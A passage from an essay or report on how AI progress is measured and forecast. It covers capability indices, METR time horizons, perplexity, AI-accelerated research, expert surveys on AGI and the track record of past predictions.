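The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability *C* equals a test's difficulty *D* should score 50%, and a larger slope *α* makes scores rise faster with capability around that point. A program fits *C*, *D* and *α* to all the known scores together.

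*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way of linking tests so that models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a newer model scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 90% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, each of the two newer models is 22 points ahead of the one before it, so the newest is 44 points ahead of the oldest.

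Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, 150. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

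The same 14-point gain raises scores more on benchmarks with a steeper slope. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and the gain raises an expected score from 50% to 75%. On ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, it raises the score from 50% to 95%.

A single number is a poor way to find a missing ability. If no model ever improved on one of the 41 benchmarks, the program would mostly treat that benchmark as very hard or very shallow, and the index would keep rising with the other 40. Abilities that no benchmark covers don't affect the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

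### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is

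1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and *b* controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes people 2 hours.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish them much faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

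The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Its length is much less certain than its growth rate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those, while the rest relied on estimates. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

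In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if those figures were wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, each horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37 hours.

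*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that the difficulty of the tasks models could do rose at a constant rate.

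### Prediction error as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that AI companies should compare their models by a more basic measure, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 2 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits and not to pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

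OpenAI measures this error on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives errors of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these errors, the models typically give the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at errors of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%.

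However, nobody has a formula that connects these numbers to abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls prediction error an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits. It leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same error, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, a difference of slightly more than a year's progress at Epoch AI's rate. He also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards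 more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own code, so their numbers aren't comparable.

Models with public weights give a rough idea of how much progress prediction error misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with the same prediction error, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure the result applies to the leading private models, but it suggests that AI could keep improving at a fair pace even if prediction error stopped falling.

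### Why a steady trend can't rule out a ceiling

Amodei's forecast of AGI assumes that the present trend will continue. Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as bacteria in a dish, slow down as they approach a limit. In the standard model of this, logistic growth, a quantity *x* with a limit *K* grows at the rate

r × (1 − x/K)

where *r* is the rate it would have without any limit. At a hundredth of the limit, the quantity still grows at 99% of *r*, and at a tenth of the limit it grows at 90%.

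Suppose that present methods could never exceed a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that without this ceiling the horizon would double every 4 months. At 16 hours, it would be doubling every 4.4 months, a slowdown only slightly larger than the changes ErnestScribbler got by analysing the same data differently. After another 25 months, the horizon would be 143 hours, while extending the original trend would give about 1,200.

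METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early part of such a curve can lead to wildly different estimates of the limit. Both reasons are sound, but they mean that the data can't show whether progress has a distant limit or none. A steady trend is good evidence that progress won't stop next month, but much weaker evidence about whether it will continue for a hundred months.

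### How new methods add up to a smooth line

Progress can also look smooth because each new method arrives before the last one stops producing gains. OpenAI's recent models are a rough example. Mowshowitz points out that prediction error differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning models and other later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

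The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this chart is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little test data and changed how its models divide text into tokens. The flat period is easier to believe than the exact size of the later acceleration, because it fits what is known about OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o.

A simple calculation shows how hard such changes can be to detect. Suppose researchers invent an important method every two years, and each one eventually adds 28 points to the index. The gain comes slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, with the middle 80% taking 2.2 years. The total then rises by between 12 and 16 points a year and never strays more than 0.7 points from a straight line. That deviation would be too small to see in the real index, where Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with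 a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

Now suppose the inventions stop. When the last method is halfway through its gains, the index is still rising by 15 points a year, but two years later it is rising by about 1. A smooth trend is therefore compatible with the moderate claim, and even with every one of those methods having been indispensable. It could equally come from hundreds of small improvements, with no important method among them.

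The real trend has not been perfectly smooth. The best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, and that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. This is some evidence that reasoning was more than another small improvement, though the timing alone can't show how much of the change came from the idea and how much from the extra computation used.

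### What a missing ability would look like

If present methods lack some ability, scores on tasks that need it should stay flat while scores on other tasks rise. But a flat score is not enough, because a test can simply be too hard for a while. The formula behind the index shows this. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.21, and models that gain 14 points a year:

| Year | Model's capability | Expected score |
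|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 159 | 3% |
| 2 | 173 | 40% |
| 3 | 187 | 93% |

Models' capability had been rising steadily, but after the first year a critic could have said they were making almost no progress on this test. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a similar pattern over six months. A score that stays at 30% through several generations of models would be much better evidence of a missing ability, especially if other tests on which models once scored 30% had since become easy.

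Open-ended work is the most likely place to find such a pattern. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models' judgement is poor, but showing that it has stopped improving would require repeating the same test over several generations of models. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, starting from different levels, so models in those fields seem to be behind but still improving.

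The technology writer Ramez Naam has collected figures from real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length expected from extending METR's trend using scores on the capabilities index. The expected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the projections did. Slow growth on messy work could come from a missing ability or from the many small obstacles that clean benchmarks leave out. Scores on TASTE, the small test of research judgement described in the last section, are closer to flat.

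### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend can also underestimate future progress if AI speeds up research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

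Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

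METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present speed-up. It is confident, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, though someone who looked only at released models could argue for that reading.

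Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods multiplied by more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it without more compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

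Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR avoided this problem in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving everyone the same task and assigning them different models at random. People working with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in 8 hours with the older Opus 4.6. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times over another AI model, on one task with a clear measure of success.

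Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026) disagrees. In September, before METR published its assessment, he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down.

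In the simplest version of such a loop, each unit of progress leads to *q* more units by making AI a better researcher. The total is 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *q*) if *q* is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has a *q* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25% to progress. METR's estimates imply a stronger loop. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 40% of the new pace, which makes *q* about 0.4. That is still too weak to sustain itself, but *q* could rise as models get better at research. Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's figures don't show any either, but they are strong evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

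Faster research could also shorten the wait for a missing method. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives an even chance of another transformer-sized advance within nine years. If AI doubled the speed of the search, that would fall to four and a half. But most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that even Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. Models can already run and improve experiments very quickly. If researchers have already proposed the missing method but never tested it at scale, that speed may be enough to find it. If nobody has thought of it yet, the speed-up depends on models getting better at choosing what to try.

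## What experts believe and how past forecasts fared

Trends alone can't show whether AGI needs a new method, so many people ask what AI researchers think. They usually quote a figure from the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the society's survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

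### What the 76% rejected

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in companies, and roughly a fifth of the total were students. Respondents could choose which topics to cover. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. If 40% answered the questions on AGI, the sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because researchers with strong views on AGI were probably more likely to answer.

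Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the result only to language models, but the question covered all current approaches and was about scaling them up, not improving them. Deutsch, who wants a new theory, and LeCun, who wants a new architecture, could both have answered "very unlikely". So could an incrementalist, since hardly any of them expect size alone to be enough.

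Other answers suggest that most respondents had methods in mind. In one, 61.8% said that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Those techniques already exist, so these respondents apparently wanted a different mixture of methods rather than a theory of intelligence. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on robots, wrote that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for human-level machines. The survey therefore supports the moderate claim more than the strong one and counts only slightly against the incremental view.

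It is also out of date, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. One of its members, Stuart Russell, said at the time that the benefits of conventional scaling had obviously plateaued about a year earlier, according to TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough*. His statement fairly described OpenAI's base models then, but it left out the gains from reasoning training, and the plateau has since ended.

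### Whether opinion moved in 2026

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., March 2026) reports a much larger survey of 4,260 researchers, of whom 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. This is compatible with the AAAI result, since someone can think that AGI is inevitable and that it needs new methods. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, so the survey doesn't measure their views in 2026.

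No large survey seems to have repeated the AAAI question since. The best recent evidence comes from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

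The institute's definition requires an AGI to outperform at least 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. But the AGI doesn't have to control a body or invent anything.

The institute had asked the same people in summer 2025 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity and 9 means one like agriculture. By spring 2026 both groups' averages had risen slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters.

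Some well-known forecasters shortened their timelines much further in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August the most optimistic of them had given this only an even chance before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's change of mind is more informative than the others' because he had argued that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

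### Hassabis and Legg

In 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away (roughly 2030–2035) and that one or two breakthroughs were probably still missing. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years (2028–2029). He still thinks a big idea may well be missing, so his shorter timeline is little support for the view that steady improvement will be enough. He defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is among the strictest definitions in use.

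Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI. Minimal AGI could do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, while full AGI would also have to match what exceptional people achieve in science or the arts. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

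Legg's forecast has changed little. At the end of 2011, before AlexNet, he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028. Few others have kept to a date for so long.

Other company leaders mean different things by AGI. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considers himself "70 to 80% there", but he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had already been achieved. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

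### Promises that came too early

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He expected such a computer to have about a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, which is close to what a good home computer had in 2000. Computers took about 25 years longer than he predicted to play the game that well. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

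Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A program proved a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so both took about four times as long as predicted. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but neither forecast came true.

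### Limits that didn't hold

Critics have made wrong forecasts with about as much confidence. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and lost to one two years later. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, because playing that well would require general intelligence. Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

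Hofstadter's mistake is especially relevant to claims that general AI needs a missing insight, because he assumed that an impressive ability had to depend on whatever makes people generally intelligent. Simon and Newell treated playing chess and proving theorems as important steps for much the same reason.

The most recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results arrived about 28 years earlier than that estimate. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

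The expert panel did better, but it still seems to have underestimated progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026. One such surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since things with a 7% chance do happen. But the result favours a forecaster who gave it 50% over one who gave it 7% by a factor of about seven. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

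Some forecasters did not underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, were about right on benchmarks related to AI research in 2025. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Although most forecasters underestimated what models could do, they were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

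### Why expertise helped so little

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's.

The study doesn't show that experts predict no better than anyone else, because its data didn't record who was an expert. The comparison instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Katja Grace, who runs a long series of surveys of AI researchers, pointed this out in 2016, and the study's researchers agreed that it was an error.

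Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why expertise should help so little doesn't depend on the error. Drawing on the work of the psychologist James Shanteau, they argued that people become reliable judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, while someone who predicts the arrival of AGI gets it once, perhaps decades later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, likewise warn that the people they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

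Researchers' answers suggest that they don't have firm knowledge of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Feedback seems to help forecasters where it exists. Todd's early forecasts underestimated progress because he partly expected it to return to its older, slower trend. He had also overlooked that, when benchmark scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes. But a forecaster can get better at predicting next year's scores without knowing whether present methods have a ceiling.

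### Who gains from which forecast

Company leaders benefit when investors and recruits believe AGI is close. They may also believe it sincerely, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company trying to build it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recommends looking at AI researchers in general to reduce this selection effect.

The wider group has interests too. Most academics can't afford to train the largest models, so it would suit them if progress depended on ideas. Many AAAI members have spent their careers on the symbolic techniques that most respondents thought necessary. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars on the premise that the leading laboratories are missing something. Marcus has publicly criticized neural networks for decades, and Buntz describes how Marcus relished a message from Sutton praising him for making the case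 against language models before others did. People who warn of imminent danger, including Lifland and his colleagues, get more attention if AGI seems near. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, and in his review he defends an article in which he had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030.

A forecast is less informative when the forecaster has an interest in making it, though it may still be right. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of predicting AGI soon if it is coming soon, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 50% likely should move only to 54% after hearing the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a critic who would say progress had hit a limit after almost any new model. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would disappoint many people in 2025, but that release turned out to be a poor guide to progress the following year.

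Statements that go against the speaker's interests are stronger evidence. Hassabis sells AI built on present methods but thinks they may lack a big idea. Marcus, a critic of those methods, calls the Riemann proof amazing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A slowdown could cost their employers money, but the request also makes their products sound powerful, so it isn't wholly against their interests. One of them, Stephanie Chan, writes that progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions", which means she should update further if the surprises are always in the same direction.

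### How much weight to give them

Researchers deserve considerable trust on what present models get wrong and which remedies have failed, because they know a great deal about both. But nobody has had any feedback on whether AGI needs a new method, because nobody has built AGI. Someone who started with even odds on the moderate claim might reasonably judge the AAAI survey result to be 1.5 times as likely if a new method is needed as if it isn't. That would raise their probability for the claim to 60%, not to the survey's 76%. Models' performance since then should count for more than the survey.

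Forecast dates deserve even less weight, though still some. In the same year, informed people have given median dates ranging from 2027 to 2050 for roughly this kind of machine, partly because they define it differently. This spread is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that AGI will or won't arrive by 2030.
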